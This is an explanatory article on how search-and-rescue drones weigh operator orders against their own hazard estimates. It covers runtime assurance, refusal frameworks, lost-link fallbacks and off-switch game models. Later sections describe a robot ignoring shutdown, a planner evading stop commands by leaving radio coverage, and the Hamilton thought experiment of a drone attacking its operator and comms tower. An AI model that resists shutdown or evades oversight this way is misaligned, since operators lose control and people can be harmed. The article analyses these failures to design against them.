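Entering the report as evidence limits the damage if the witness is mistaken, but a correct report may have no effect for a while. In a reset, the software recalculates the beliefs from the starting information, such as the terrain, the weather and the description of the missing person, and drops what it has inferred from clues since. If the operator is wrong, the search loses good evidence.

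A reset makes sense when the operator learns that the starting information was wrong. If the drones have been looking for a girl in a red hat and her parents now say the hat was blue, every relevance rating used the wrong description. The software should start again with the new description and reassess the stored pictures of the clues, because one more piece of evidence wouldn't correct the old ratings. It should also keep the old beliefs, in case the parents' first description was right.

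## Checking an instruction before obeying it

A drone must respond to an order to descend within seconds, but its planner may be a trained network that nobody can test in every situation. Engineers therefore add a safety supervisor that checks the actions the planner proposes. If an action fails the check, the drone switches to a simple fallback manoeuvre that engineers have already proven. They call this runtime assurance because the checking happens during the flight.

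### How runtime assurance works

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a monitor that decides whether that controller may stay in control, and a safe controller that usually performs less well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit what the untrusted controller may do rather than prove it safe. *E2E-Fly* (2026) describes a small example, a research quadrotor that follows a trained network until a person or an automatic check switches it to a steady hover.

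A supervisor that only checked whether the drone was clear of obstacles now would act too late. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't avoid doing so. The drone that flew at a cable at 5 metres per second needed 5.6 m to stop, including its reaction time. When it is 5 m from the cable, braking can no longer save it. The supervisor therefore has to look ahead:

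1. Predict where the drone will be if it obeys for another moment.
2. Simulate the fallback from that point.
3. Allow the order if the simulated fallback stays clear of every hazard and ends in a state the drone can hold, such as a hover or, for a fixed-wing aircraft, a circle.
4. Otherwise, start the fallback now, while it still works.

The supervisor's check doesn't depend on how the planner or the operator reached a decision, so engineers can replace the planner without proving the supervisor correct again. But the check requires an accurate simulation of the fallback, and simulation errors grow the further ahead it predicts.

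Designers also have to choose when the supervisor gives control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "unlatched" if it returns control as soon as the danger has passed. Such a system can switch back and forth rapidly near a limit. A "latched" system keeps control until it meets a separate condition, such as a person looking at the problem and releasing the latch.

The standards body ASTM includes this arrangement in its guidance for drones, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), under which a human may act as either the untrusted function or the fallback. If the operator is the untrusted function, the supervisor can override their command. If the operator is the fallback, they take over when the planner fails, which works only if the hazard leaves them time to react.

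Virginia Tech's *Trusted Real-Time Discrimination and Override of Unsanctioned UAV Behavior* describes monitors on isolated hardware that check both sensor data and operators' commands. The project page suggests that such monitors could essentially replace human oversight. A river search would still need that oversight, because the monitors have no data on a helicopter that only the operator has heard about.

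Simple checks can work on real aircraft. Ramos Silva and Burke ordered an airborne drone to a target 30 m outside its geofence. Their server rejected the order, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. This was one demonstration inside a cage, and the geofence's position was not in dispute.

### Supervising a human pilot

The strongest evidence that an automated supervisor can check a person comes from crewed aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor recognized the problem but was in another aircraft and could only shout over the radio for the student to recover. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

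The designers of that system ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or choose smaller safety buffers for low flying. It makes sense to rank preventing collisions last because the system can't prevent any if pilots have switched it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do that.

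To avoid false recoveries, the designers made the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground. That leaves the pilot no time to object. Unlike an F-16, a rotorcraft can stop in the air while it waits for its operator to answer, provided that hovering is safe there.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on a modified F-16. Their software blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre. In its simplest form, the blend is

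command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The software keeps λ at 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and raises it towards 1 as the aircraft gets close to one. With hovering as the backup and λ at 0.75, a drone using this method would descend at 1 metre per second when ordered to descend at 4.

During five flights in September 2024, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. The software passed all 14 test points, although the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls were more complicated than the software's model of them. The aircraft also bounced gently near the altitude limits as the pilot and the software made opposing control inputs. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by taking more control from the pilot, but chose not to. The software was impressive at enforcing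 known limits, but the engineers had entered those limits in advance, so the flights couldn't test what happens when a limit is wrong.

### Treating an order as a request

Nelson and colleagues, at the University of Notre Dame and Imperial College London, published a model in July 2026 that treats an operator's order to a drone as a request. The drone first pairs with one operator and turns to face them. Directions follow the operator's point of view, so "go right" sends the drone to its own left. Each request then goes through six steps:

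1. Interpret: software recognises a phrase, gesture or button press and scores its confidence in what the operator asked for.
2. Validate: the safety supervisor checks the predicted path against a set of conditions.
3. Constrain: if the path is unsafe, the software shortens it until it is safe, or rejects the request if no length works.
4. Execute: the drone flies the approved movement.
5. Monitor: software keeps checking the conditions during the movement.
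6. Complete or abort: the drone finishes, or stops and holds its position if it breaks a limit or is about to. It may then return to its anchor, a safe point that it recorded before moving.

The conditions fall into four groups, and a request must pass all of them.

| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Terrain | The drone stays above a minimum height, and its path keeps a minimum clearance from terrain and obstacles |
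| Separation | Its path keeps a minimum distance from the predicted path of every neighbouring drone |
| Flight envelope | The length of the movement, the speed and the turn rate stay within limits |
| Confidence | Confidence in the request, the drone's position and the terrain model each reach a minimum, and data on neighbouring drones are recent enough |

In Nelson and colleagues' examples, a request moves the drone at most 1 m horizontally or 0.5 m vertically, and the drone must stay within 5 m of its anchor. Each new command resets the anchor, so an operator can still move the drone a long way in small steps.

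Only one of the conditions concerns the operator. It measures whether the drone understood the request, so a mistaken order scores as highly as a correct one if both are spoken clearly.

Monitoring matters because conditions can change after the first check. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes a flaw in PX4, which checks a mission against the geofence when the operator uploads it. If the operator later adds a no-fly zone across the route, PX4 accepts the zone but doesn't reliably recheck the mission. An operator who drew a zone around a helicopter's landing site could wrongly assume that the drone would avoid it.

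### The cable

Suppose the line that the lidar detected near the river bank is 6 m directly below the drone, and the minimum clearance is 2 m. The operator says "go down", and the speech software recognises the phrase with high confidence. The planner proposes descending 0.5 m, which passes every check. The next seven requests lead to the same descent and also pass, which brings the drone to 2 m above the line. The drone rejects the ninth request because descending any further would break the clearance limit.

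This works only if the cable is in the terrain model. The safety check uses the drone's state, the terrain model, the neighbouring drones and the confidence values, but has no separate input for live lidar readings. If no other software adds the cable to the model, the ninth request also passes, and the twelfth brings the drone down onto the cable. The monitoring step wouldn't help, because it checks clearance against the same model.

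To use this method safely, a designer would need to add lidar detections to the terrain model within a fraction of a second. In tests, Nelson and colleagues added obstacles while the program was running, and it stopped or shortened the movements that would have come too close.

Those tests used a lab prototype with a simple simulated drone, and people made the gestures at close range in good conditions. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't yet account for wind, GPS drift or communication delay, which could matter a great deal with such small movements. The standard deviation of 1.2 m used for position error in the earlier examples is more than twice the length of one downward step. With an error that large, the drone could be much closer to a correctly mapped cable than the software computes.

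### When the operator insists

Nelson and colleagues do not describe an override that would let an operator force a blocked movement. The operator can repeat the request, but the drone will run the same checks on the same data. The operator can also ask for a different movement or wait for the data to change.

Operators can't give the drone a reason for an instruction, either. The prototype's speech software recognizes only a fixed list of phrases, so it would ignore both "a crew took that mast down last year" and "there's a helicopter coming". The model is for small adjustments, and another part of the system could handle such messages. But an operator who is sure of the facts and can't tell the drone may pick up the handheld controller, whose commands can bypass the obstacle checks.

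The F-16 system's off switch avoids this problem, but an operator who used one to correct the mast's map entry would also lose protection from every other obstacle. A narrower override would let the operator set aside one named objection for one descent. The drone would ignore the map's record of that mast but still stop for anything its lidar detected.

### Five tests for accepting a command

A drone needs a way to say why it has refused, and to take in the answer. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built a robot that could do both in a simple form. They proposed five tests that a command should pass before a robot accepts it:

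1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do it right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to obey?
5. Normative permissibility: would obeying break a rule, such as one against causing harm?

An order to leave the river because of a helicopter easily passes the first two checks. The third is harder to pass if the drone has its camera on a person in the water. The fourth would prevent a stranger on the bank from sending the drone away, even if the stranger was right about the helicopter.

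For the last two tests, Briggs and Scheutz wrote formal rules. The robot adopts a goal if it is obligated to and is not permitted to refuse. It is permitted to refuse anything that could harm anyone, including itself. A drone couldn't use the second rule unchanged, because every flight could harm someone. The rule would need a threshold for how likely and how serious the harm was.

In one demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot standing at an edge to walk forward. The robot's sonar found no support ahead, so it refused and said why. When the person repeated the order, it refused again because walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot accepted this and walked forward at the next command.

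The person could tell from the robot's reason what kind of information could change its decision, and the robot's rules allowed for an exception. But the robot couldn't check the person's promise to catch it at the edge. Being unable to check matters more when an operator tells a drone that a mast is gone, because the operator can be sincere and still wrong, whereas the person making the promise controls whether they keep it.

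The robot also refused the second time from memory, without taking another sonar reading. A drone should check its sensors again before refusing a repeated order, because the operator may have noticed a change. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, a later paper by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, still describes the rejection dialogues that robots can hold as rudimentary.

### Which refusals a user may overrule

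In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) sort a machine's refusals by the reason for them. They argue that the machine should justify every refusal and that people should be able to overrule some refusals but not others. This is a position paper, and they haven't built or tested a system that follows it.

| Reason for refusing | May the user overrule it? |
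|---|---|
| The task isn't feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

The distinction between the user and other people rests on consent. A user can accept a risk to themselves, but not on behalf of a worker standing nearby. The principle is sound, but Slavkovik and colleagues don't apply it consistently. Their first example is a robot guide dog that refuses to lead its blind owner into the path of a car. They say the owner should have no choice here, but according to their table, the owner could overrule the dog.

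They propose two channels of communication. Through one, the machine justifies its refusal, for example with a safety analysis. Through the other, the user proves that they have the authority to overrule it and accepts liability for what follows. When the machine objects on ethical or legal grounds, the two sides should also hold a structured dialogue. (Whether an operator can take on that liability in aviation depends on the law.)

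### The mast

Suppose the drone uses this table when its operator insists that the mast is gone. If a crash would damage only the drone, the row for the machine's safety applies, and the operator can overrule the refusal because the search is an emergency. If someone might be lying below, the row for other people's safety applies, and the operator can't overrule the refusal. The missing person could be anywhere along the bank, so the drone can't tell which row applies.

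Both rows also assume that the mast exists. The table sorts refusals by who would be harmed, but the operator is disputing that there is anything to hit, not offering to accept a risk. If the operator is right, none of the safety rows applies, and if they are wrong, accepting liability won't protect anyone under the drone. A drone that followed the table strictly could reject every correction to an outdated map entry whenever someone might be below.

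Slavkovik and colleagues recognise that machines can be wrong and want the machine to reconsider after a user objects. However, they call for a structured dialogue only when the objection is ethical or legal. When a machine refuses for safety reasons, they treat overriding it as only a matter of authority and liability. The dispute over the mast needs a dialogue at least as much, because evidence could settle it.

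So the drone should try to establish the facts before it consults the table. Once the operator has confirmed the drone's position, the drone can show the map entry with its date and source, and ask how the operator knows that this particular mast is gone. It can then approach slowly, with its speed limited by a filter like the one in the cable example, until its lidar is close enough to detect a mast. If repeated scans reach the ground behind the mast's recorded position without detecting a mast, the drone should drop its objection.

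If mist still hides the spot, some risk remains. Whether the drone should go ahead then depends partly on who would bear that risk and how bad each possible mistake would be.

### When no instruction can arrive

An operator can't correct a drone that has lost its link. By default, PX4 first holds the drone's position to give a pilot time to step in, according to *Glitch in the Sky* (2026). If nobody does, PX4 takes a final action such as returning to the launch point, landing or, at the extreme, shutting off the motors.

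NASA developed a more detailed scheme for drones in cities. Baculi and Ippolito, in *Onboard Decision-Making for Nominal and Contingency sUAS Flight*, describe software that places the drone in one of four flight states:

- Nominal: the drone follows its original plan with everything working.
- Off-Nominal: it has lost some capability, but still heads for its planned landing site.
- Alternate Land: it flies to another site, which the planners reserved before take-off.
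- Land Now: it lands immediately where it is, as safely as it can.

The state depends on what has failed.

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| Link to the ground | Off-Nominal while the drone tries to reconnect, then Alternate Land if it can't |
| Onboard navigation | Off-Nominal if outside tracking can still locate the drone, otherwise Alternate Land |
| Link to other drones | Alternate Land if the site is within 200 m, otherwise Land Now |

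The software treats losing contact with other drones as more urgent than losing contact with the operator. Baculi and Ippolito consider the link between aircraft the only reliable way to detect other vehicles at high speed, so a drone that loses this link declares "Distress", the most serious of four emergency phases. A drone that loses only its ground link starts in the milder "Uncertainty" phase because it can still land safely.

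In the simulation, the drone waited 10 seconds for the ground link to return, but Baculi and Ippolito intended the real limit to be 5 to 10 minutes. At 12 metres per second, a drone covers 3.6 to 7.2 km in that time, and nobody can warn it of a new hazard. A long wait makes sense on a route with good information and few people below, but much less sense on a search where conditions keep changing.

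Another weakness is that if the drone's navigation has degraded and outside tracking has failed, the software sends the drone to a different landing site, which it may no longer be able to find. Baculi and Ippolito tested the scheme only in simulation, with fixed routes and failures they triggered by pressing buttons. Their software couldn't yet handle two emergencies at once, such as a navigation failure and an obstacle across the route.

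The danger of a lost control link depends on the drone's fallback. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) sets design targets for search and rescue in thinly populated areas. The drones should lose their control link less than once in 100,000 hours, and a single drone should crash out of control less than once in 10 million hours. If the link failed at the limit of its target, fewer than one lost link in 100 could end in such a crash without missing the crash target, even if crashes had no other cause.

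The same framework classes a failure to find the missing person as "Minor". That may be reasonable if the rating counts only harm that the aircraft itself causes, but the person could die if the drone abandons the search too readily.

### Hovering, returning and landing

Every fallback depends on conditions that may not hold when the drone needs it.

| Fallback | What it needs | How it could fail on the river |
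|---|---|---|
| Hover | Clear air, enough battery and a way to hold position | A helicopter arrives, the battery runs down, or the drone drifts with the current |
| Return | A correct position, a clear route and enough battery | The route crosses a ridge, a new crane or restricted airspace |
| Land | Clear, firm ground below | The drone comes down in the water, on a road or on the person it is looking for |

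A drone can enter restricted airspace even if its geofence is correct. *Mission (Im)Possible* includes a case in which a drone returns to a location inside a no-fly zone. The autopilot may enforce the fence during the mission but break it during the fallback, so designers need to test the geofence and the fallback together.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, set out a rule that would prevent many of these failures. Wherever the planner may operate, the drone must have a monitor that can detect trouble and a fallback that works there. If either is missing, the designers have to add it or keep the planner out. On the river, a drone might land on an open gravel bank but fly home from a stretch of deep water. If a gorge has no landing place and no safe way home without a link, the drone shouldn't enter it unless the operator can keep the link working, for example by moving to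 where they can see into the gorge.

Plans made before the flight can't include what the operator learns during it. Suppose the operator warns the drone about the helicopter and the link then fails. An autopilot may climb to a set height before returning home, which could take the drone into the helicopter's path. If the software treats the warning as an order that ended when the link failed, the drone may still climb. The software should store the warning as information about the airspace, so that the drone stays low and moves away from the river, or lands if there is clear ground below.

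## When deferring to the operator is the better choice

An operator's warning about a helicopter is both an order to leave and evidence about the airspace. The drone can treat any instruction as evidence and use it to update its estimate of each hazard's probability. It can then compare the expected losses from complying, refusing, and waiting or looking again. To calculate an action's expected loss, the drone multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results.

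### The mast in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the map gives a 90% chance that the mast at the bend is still standing, and the operator says that a crew removed it. When a mast has gone, operators who know the area say "removed" 95% of the time. When it is still there, they say so 2% of the time, perhaps because they are thinking of another mast. The chance that the mast stands is now

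(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.018 / 0.113 = 0.159

So one sentence from the operator lowers the chance of a mast from 90% to about 16%, which is still too high for a descent. If a collision counts as a loss of 1,000 and an abort, which leaves this stretch of bank unsearched, counts as a loss of 50, then descending at once has an expected loss of 159. Descending would be better than aborting only if the chance of a mast were below 50 / 1,000, or 5%.

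The drone could also move a little closer and use its camera, at a cost of 5 in time and battery. Suppose the camera misses a standing mast 5% of the time, and correctly finds nothing 98% of the time when the mast has gone. After a clear view, the chance that the mast stands is

(0.159 × 0.05) / (0.159 × 0.05 + 0.841 × 0.98) ≈ 0.01

Descending then has a penalty of about 10, so it is better than aborting. If the camera does detect a mast, the chance goes back up to 90% and the drone aborts.

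| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Descend at once | 159 |
| Abort at once | 50 |
| Look, then descend only if the view is clear | 21 |

Looking first would still be the best choice if the penalty for looking were 30 instead of 5. But looking is useful only because of the operator's report. Without it, a clear view would lower the chance from 90% to 31%, and the drone would abort whatever the camera showed.

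The result depends heavily on how often operators say "removed" about a mast that is still standing. If they did so 10% of the time instead of 2%, their report would lower the chance that the mast is standing only to 49%. Looking first would then have an expected loss of 53, slightly more than aborting. A designer would need evidence of real operators' reliability to set this error rate, and would also have to calibrate the map's 90%.

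### An operator who reads the same map

Suppose the operator has never been to this bend and is reading the same old map on a laptop. They tell the drone to stay up because the map shows a mast. They would have said this whether or not a crew had taken the mast down, so the chance stays at 90%.

If the drone counted the reply as independent evidence, with the error rates used above, it would raise the chance to 99.4%. This mistake would also make the drone harder to correct, because a clear camera view would then lower the chance only to 90%, rather than to the correct 31%.

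An operator with only the map might also say "removed" by mistake, for example after looking at the wrong bend. That mistake is equally likely whether the mast is standing or gone, so the chance again stays at 90% and the drone should abort. The same word from someone who watched the crew at work would have justified a look. The drone should therefore ask how the operator knows, and treat "I saw them take it down" as good evidence but not "it isn't on my screen".

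### Disputes about facts and disputes about goals

An operator who wants the drone to descend may agree with it about the mast but think the search is worth the risk. In the drone's calculation, such a statement about goals changes how bad each outcome is considered to be, whereas a claim about the facts would change the probabilities.

Suppose the operator says that someone on the bank will die unless the drone gets a closer look, which raises the penalty for aborting from 50 to 500. With a 16% chance of a mast, descending at once has an expected penalty of 159, so it is now better than aborting. Checking for the mast first is better still, at 97, but if mist made that impossible, the drone should descend. This assumes that a crash would destroy only the drone. The operator can't lower the penalty for a crash that harms a person below, for the same reason that they couldn't overrule a refusal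 made for that person's safety.

The side with the better evidence should usually prevail in a dispute about facts, but evidence often can't settle a dispute about goals. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of an assistant robot that refuses to fetch its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic. The robot and its owner could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it should fetch the beer. In a search, the operator is responsible for the priorities and usually knows more about them, so the drone should normally defer on goals, unless that would break the law or endanger other people.

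The operator's instructions can also conflict. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) distinguishes rejecting a single command from disobeying it to serve the plan behind it. If the operator has asked for a search of both banks and then orders a descent that would use the battery needed for the second bank, the drone can point out the conflict. But it should comply if the operator repeats the order, since they may have changed the plan.

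### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known mathematical model of deference, describes a robot whose goal is to do what its human wants, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Being switched off has a value of zero.

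Suppose a drone computes a 70% chance that a low pass is worth +10 to its operator and a 30% chance that it is worth −20, because the operator may not want the noise near an injured person. Acting at once is worth

(0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 20) = +1

If the operator always makes the right choice, they will allow the good pass and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = +7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and that it gains whenever the action might be either good or bad.

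People make mistakes, so the model also covers a human who errs more often when little is at stake:

chance of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

U is the action's value to the human, and a larger β means the operator makes more mistakes. With β = 5, the operator would allow the +10 pass 88% of the time and the −20 pass 2% of the time. Waiting would be worth 6.1, still much better than acting. But if the drone were 99% sure that the pass was good, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting only 8.7, so it would go ahead without the operator.

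A robot in this model defers because it is unsure and because the human is competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use.

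*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other beliefs and other kinds of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. Some uncertainty isn't always enough, as in the example of the drone that was 99% sure.

The original model assumes that there is only one decision, that asking has no downside, and that the human knows what the action is worth. The last assumption fails in the case of the mast, because an operator who is wrong about the mast doesn't know what the descent is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote, where they note that even a robot that knew the human's wishes exactly might need an off switch, because the human may know a crucial fact that the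 robot doesn't.

### Learning from a series of orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives many orders and learns from them what the human wants. Each possible action has features, such as flight time and battery use. The human attaches a weight to each feature, and an action's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The robot doesn't know the weights, so it estimates them from the orders so far. It then takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if the human has just ordered a different one.

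The best possible robot always obeys a human who never makes mistakes. If the human makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model can do better than an obedient one, but only by sometimes disobeying. As its estimate improves, it eventually follows only the orders that are best.

However, the robot's model may be wrong. In simulations, Milli and colleagues left some of the features the human cared about out of the robot's model. The robot then obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot became more obedient and still did better than a fully obedient one.

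A drone could easily have this problem. Suppose its model includes flight time and battery use but not downwash, the wind from its rotors. The operator keeps sending it the long way round a casualty to keep the wind off them. The drone's model contains no good reason for these orders, so the drone may treat them as mistakes and fly straight over the casualty.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it estimates the operator's preferences from that order alone and checks whether the estimate would lead it to choose the same action. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass, so one that often fails probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, the test improved the performance of the robot with missing features and did no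 lasting harm to the others. On a real drone, the safety supervisor would have to stay on during the trial because the drone would obey bad orders too.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should make robots err on the side of obedience until the models are better. That is good advice about preferences, but it doesn't directly apply to the mast, because their robot knows the features of each action and is unsure only how much weight a person gives each feature. If a drone has the wrong distance to a mast, learning the operator's preferences more accurately won't correct the error.

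### When the goal itself is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a more basic objection. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot shares the human's goal but has to learn what it is. Carey supposes that the programmers have a 10% chance of making a sign error in the formula for the goal, and that the error does harm half the time. In that 5% of cases, the robot takes an action worth −50 whatever the human orders. The average loss across all cases is therefore 2.5, while the human can never gain more than 2.

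Carey then adds a shutdown command that the robot can weigh like any other order. This doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that shutting down would be worse and carries on. If the programmers instead force the robot to obey the command, the human can get an average of +0.9. But the gain disappears if the robot can avoid situations where the command works.

A drone's planner could avoid a stop command by choosing a route where the radio link drops out. This could happen just because a route behind a ridge scored higher, even if the planner had no goal of escaping control. So the stop command should go to a simple program outside the planner, and the designers should require every route to stay within radio coverage. They can still let the drone learn from its operator's orders in everyday decisions, where an error in its model does less damage.

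### Colonel Hamilton's story

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave what became a well-known example of a drone with a badly specified reward. In his account, the drone's task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final "go" or "no go". Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator, whose refusals kept it from earning points. When the trainers penalized it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

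Nobody ran such a simulation. Hamilton later said he "misspoke", and Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) quotes the Air Force's denial. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Navy Times reported that Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, but the story is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

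The thought experiment does show a real error in the reward. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for destroying a site and nothing for a "no go". It then misses out on 10 points each time the operator refuses a strike, even if the operator has good reasons. Taking away points for killing the operator leaves every other way of blocking a refusal unpenalized, including attacking the tower. The trainers could keep adding penalties and still miss a way for the drone to block a refusal.

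The drone in the off-switch game would treat "no go" as evidence that the strike was a bad idea, so it would have a reason to keep the tower standing. Trainers could also award points only for strikes the operator approved. That would remove the reason to attack the tower, but it would give the drone a reason to exaggerate how certain targets were to win approval.

A civil drone could have a milder version of the same fault. If training rewards a search drone for the area it covers, every recall lowers its score, and it may learn to fly more often in places where recalls don't reach it.

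### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

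| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. This rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old system immediately and waits only when the code is for the new one, because code for the old system does little harm on the wrong computer. So the best policy can involve acting without permission even when the person is perfectly rational.

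Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. This supports showing the operator the map entry, its date and the lidar scan. An operator who has all of that, and also remembers the crew taking the mast down, can decide better than the drone. In practice the drone can rarely send everything. Partial communication never lowers the best result the two can achieve together, but it can mean that the machine defers less under the best policy.

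The drone's warning also has to change the operator's mind. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an AI chooses between acting and asking, and a human between trusting it and stepping in. Tong's example is a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors have found a broken bracket, which the human supervisor can't see. The pick is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and the supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault:

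(0.7 × 430) − (0.3 × 840) = +49

If the supervisor treats the robot's request for a decision as routine, they will therefore let it go ahead, and the shelf will come down just as it would have if the robot hadn't asked. If they know that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, they will stop it.

Even an imperfect warning can justify stopping the robot. By Tong's figures, stopping is right once the chance of a fault exceeds 34%. If the robot always asks when there is a fault, a request raises the chance above 34% as long as the robot asks in no more than 84% of safe cases. The danger in this example is that the operator ignores what a request implies, so a drone should state the hazard it has detected and not just ask for confirmation.

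### Commands to stop and commands to proceed

With the losses from the mast example, the drone should obey "proceed" only if the chance of a collision is below 5%, and "stop" if it is above 5%. So the drone should stop for an operator whose warnings are right only one time in ten, but the same operator would need far better evidence to send it past a mast on its map.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models a human leader who suggests actions and a follower who has better information about hazards and may disobey to prevent harm, as a guide dog does. The drone is in the dog's position when its lidar has detected a cable that the operator can't see.

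When the operator orders the drone away from the helicopter, the positions are reversed. The chance that a helicopter is coming was 62% after the receiver had picked up nothing. Suppose that staying would then carry a 1% risk of a collision, and that a collision with a crewed helicopter costs 100,000. Staying has an expected cost of

0.62 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 620

If the drone leaves, it may lose sight of a person in the water, which could also lead to a death. It can reduce both risks by moving low and to one side while keeping its camera on the water. It should start moving at once and send its questions to the operator on the way.

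A drone that decides for itself whether a stop command is justified could get this case wrong. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system based on CIRL will shut down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the human never asks for a shutdown unnecessarily and that the system knows what the human has observed. The drone hasn't heard the operator's radio, so the proof doesn't cover it.

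A drone that obeys "stop" still needs a safe way to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right response to a shutdown request can depend on the circumstances. Hovering could leave the drone in the helicopter's path, and cutting its motors could drop it on the person it had found. A designer should therefore make "stop" mean "abandon the task and take the safest fallback action", and give the motor cut-off a separate command that the operator can't trigger by accident.

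### Late and forged orders

An operator's order is based on what they saw, which may have changed by the time the order reaches the drone. Suppose the video takes one second to reach the operator, they take three seconds to respond, and the command takes another second to reach the drone. At 12 metres per second, the drone flies 60 metres in that time, so if the operator orders it to descend right away, it will start descending 60 metres further along its path than they intended.

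The ground station can attach the time and position of the video frame to each order, so that the drone can work out which place the operator meant by "here". An order to proceed should expire after a few seconds unless the drone can confirm that the situation hasn't changed. An order to stop should last longer, because acting on an old warning usually does little harm. In a repeated version of Tong's game, the human's response lags by one round, so the first warning comes too late to prevent the harm and helps only in later rounds. A drone with a slow link should therefore raise its objection well before it reaches the mast.

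The drone also needs to know who sent the order. An attacker who wanted to crash it would say "removed" whether or not the mast was standing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such an attacker forged the reply about the mast. The reply then lowers the chance of a mast only to 53%, and a clear camera view lowers it only to 5.4%, just above the 5% limit. The drone should abort, although it would have descended if the same reply had come from a confirmed operator.

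A digital signature, like the one suggested earlier for airspace permissions, would let the drone confirm who sent an order, but it wouldn't make the operator more likely to be right about the mast. The signed message should also contain a time and a serial number, so that the drone can reject a real order that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

A drone can make some use of a warning it can't authenticate. If a stranger on the bank shouts that there is a wire ahead, slowing down for another scan delays the search very little. But the drone shouldn't land on a stranger's order, because anyone could then end a search by shouting.

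### When to ask for help

Questions take up the operator's time, so the drone should weigh the interruption against what an answer might save. In the mast example, suppose the operator hasn't mentioned the mast. If the drone asks, there is an 11% chance that the operator will say "removed", which would lower the expected loss from 50 to 21. Otherwise the drone aborts, as it would have without asking. The question saves about 3 on average, so the drone shouldn't ask if the interruption is a bigger loss than that. A drone that asked about every mast on its map would mostly waste the operator's time.

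*Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone system that asks about an obstacle only if the answer could change its path. The system plans a route for each combination of possible answers, then finds the lowest-penalty series of questions that settles which route to take. In the simulations, each round of questions carried a penalty of 10, plus 1 for every obstacle it covered.

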